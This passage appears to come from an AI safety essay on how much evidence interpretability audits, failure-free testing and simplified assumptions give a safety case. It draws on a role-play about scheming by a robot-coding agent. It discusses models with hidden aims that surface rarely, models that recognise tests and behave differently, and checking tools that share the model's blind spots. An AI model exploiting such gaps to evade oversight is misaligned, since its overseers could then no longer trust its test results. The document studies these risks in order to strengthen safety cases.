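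Behavioural tests and interpretability methods are quite likely to miss the same problems. An aim that appears only in rare circumstances may leave no trace in either the behaviour or the activations that investigators collect. Zhao and colleagues describe the same difficulty for systems with a backup channel, since a hard input is likely to cause both channels to fail. For this reason, they regard how reliable each channel needs to be as an open problem.

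Under aviation guidance, according to Pothon, two tools count as dissimilar only if their makers have taken measures against common errors, such as using separate development teams or different technical approaches. The tools can't share code libraries, and even a common programming language may count against them. By this standard, a natural language autoencoder is a questionable check on the model it describes, because both of its halves start as copies of that model. Barrett and colleagues write that if an AI agent helps to write the tools that check it, the tools may share blind spots and catch no more together than one would alone.

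The direct remedy, as with the Gemini monitors, is to measure the overlap by running the audit and the behavioural tests on the same flawed models. The developer can then use the share that both miss in the calculation. This gives a fair estimate for planted flaws, though the doubt remains about whether it applies to natural ones.

### What failure-free testing shows

Ordinary testing has a stronger mathematical basis than interpretability evidence because it can bound the failure rate without anyone guessing a starting probability or a detection rate. If each trial fails with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate compatible with the results at 95% confidence, which is about $3/n$. After 3,000 failure-free trials, the bound is about 0.1%.

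The bound covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. If a hidden aim affects the model's behaviour on one input in a million, three thousand tests have about a 0.3% chance of including such an input, while a model that handles ten million requests would meet about ten of them. The tests are also not a fair sample of use if the model recognises them as tests and behaves differently.

The 0.1% and the 1.2% also measure different things. Testing puts an upper limit on how often a model fails on a known range of inputs, while the audit calculation estimates how likely the model is to have an aim that could cause failures outside that range. A safety case can use both, but a precise figure for one doesn't make the other more precise.

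Steering can show whether test trials were a fair sample, as it did for the honeypot tests on Sonnet 4.5. Internal evidence might also support the initial belief about reliability in Zhao and colleagues' calculation. They warn that a verification tool may be imperfect, so the assessor has to reduce confidence in that belief. The reduction would have to be large for an interpretability tool whose accuracy is unknown.

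### Simplifications that are "true enough"

Every figure in the audit example depends on simplifications. The calculation assumes that a model either has a harmful aim or doesn't, that the audit has a single detection rate, and that planted flaws are representative of natural ones. None of these assumptions is strictly true, but a safety case without simplifications would be too complicated to use.

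Barrett and colleagues address this problem using the philosopher Catherine Elgin's idea of a felicitous falsehood. They define it as an idealisation that is not literally true but is "true enough" to reveal important structures or risks. It differs from a useful assumption, which may turn out to be true, because it is deliberately inaccurate in a way that helps people understand something they would otherwise overlook.

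A small team tried the idea in a 12-week role-play about a fictional company, RobotCorp, which wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. Four candidates came from DeepMind's scheming argument, including the simplification that an AI's stealth is equivalent to a human's. None qualified, because three lacked evidence and became defeaters, and the company's revised argument had already replaced the fourth. A role-play this small shows that the search can expose weak assumptions, but not that it would improve a real decision.

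The same simplification may be accurate enough for one decision but not for another. An engineer can use a feature labelled "deception" to choose which transcripts to read first, because a wrong label would only waste some reading time. The label is not accurate enough to justify switching off a monitor, since the feature may activate on fiction about liars but not when the model misleads its user.

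RobotCorp's targets show how demanding a decision can be. The company wants the chance of unacceptable harm over three months to be below one in 10,000, and allows scheming to contribute at most one in 40,000. Suppose scheming harm could come only from a model with the hidden aim in the audit example. If the chance that the model has this aim is 0.35%, the company must show that such a model would cause unacceptable harm in fewer than one case in 140. If the chance is 1.2%, it must show fewer than one in 460. Either way, the company must rely on sandboxes, code review and physical limits on the robots for much of its argument. Barrett and colleagues concede that they did not derive their target, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale.

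The team could not justify deploying the agent, so they eventually changed the decision to whether the company should pay for more controls and evidence. An audit with an uncertain detection rate can reasonably inform that kind of decision, because a mistake would waste money and time but would not result in an unsafe agent being deployed.

Barrett and colleagues also want the decision-maker to keep a register of what they do not understand and whether the decision depends on it. An executive can approve a release without knowing how a sparse autoencoder works if the decision depends only on its result and the executive has good reason to trust the people who do know. But if the release depends on a search having found nothing, and the executive does not know how often the search detects the relevant kind of aim, the register should list that as a gap that matters. The executive then has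 to get the figure, find someone whose judgement on it deserves trust, or withhold approval.
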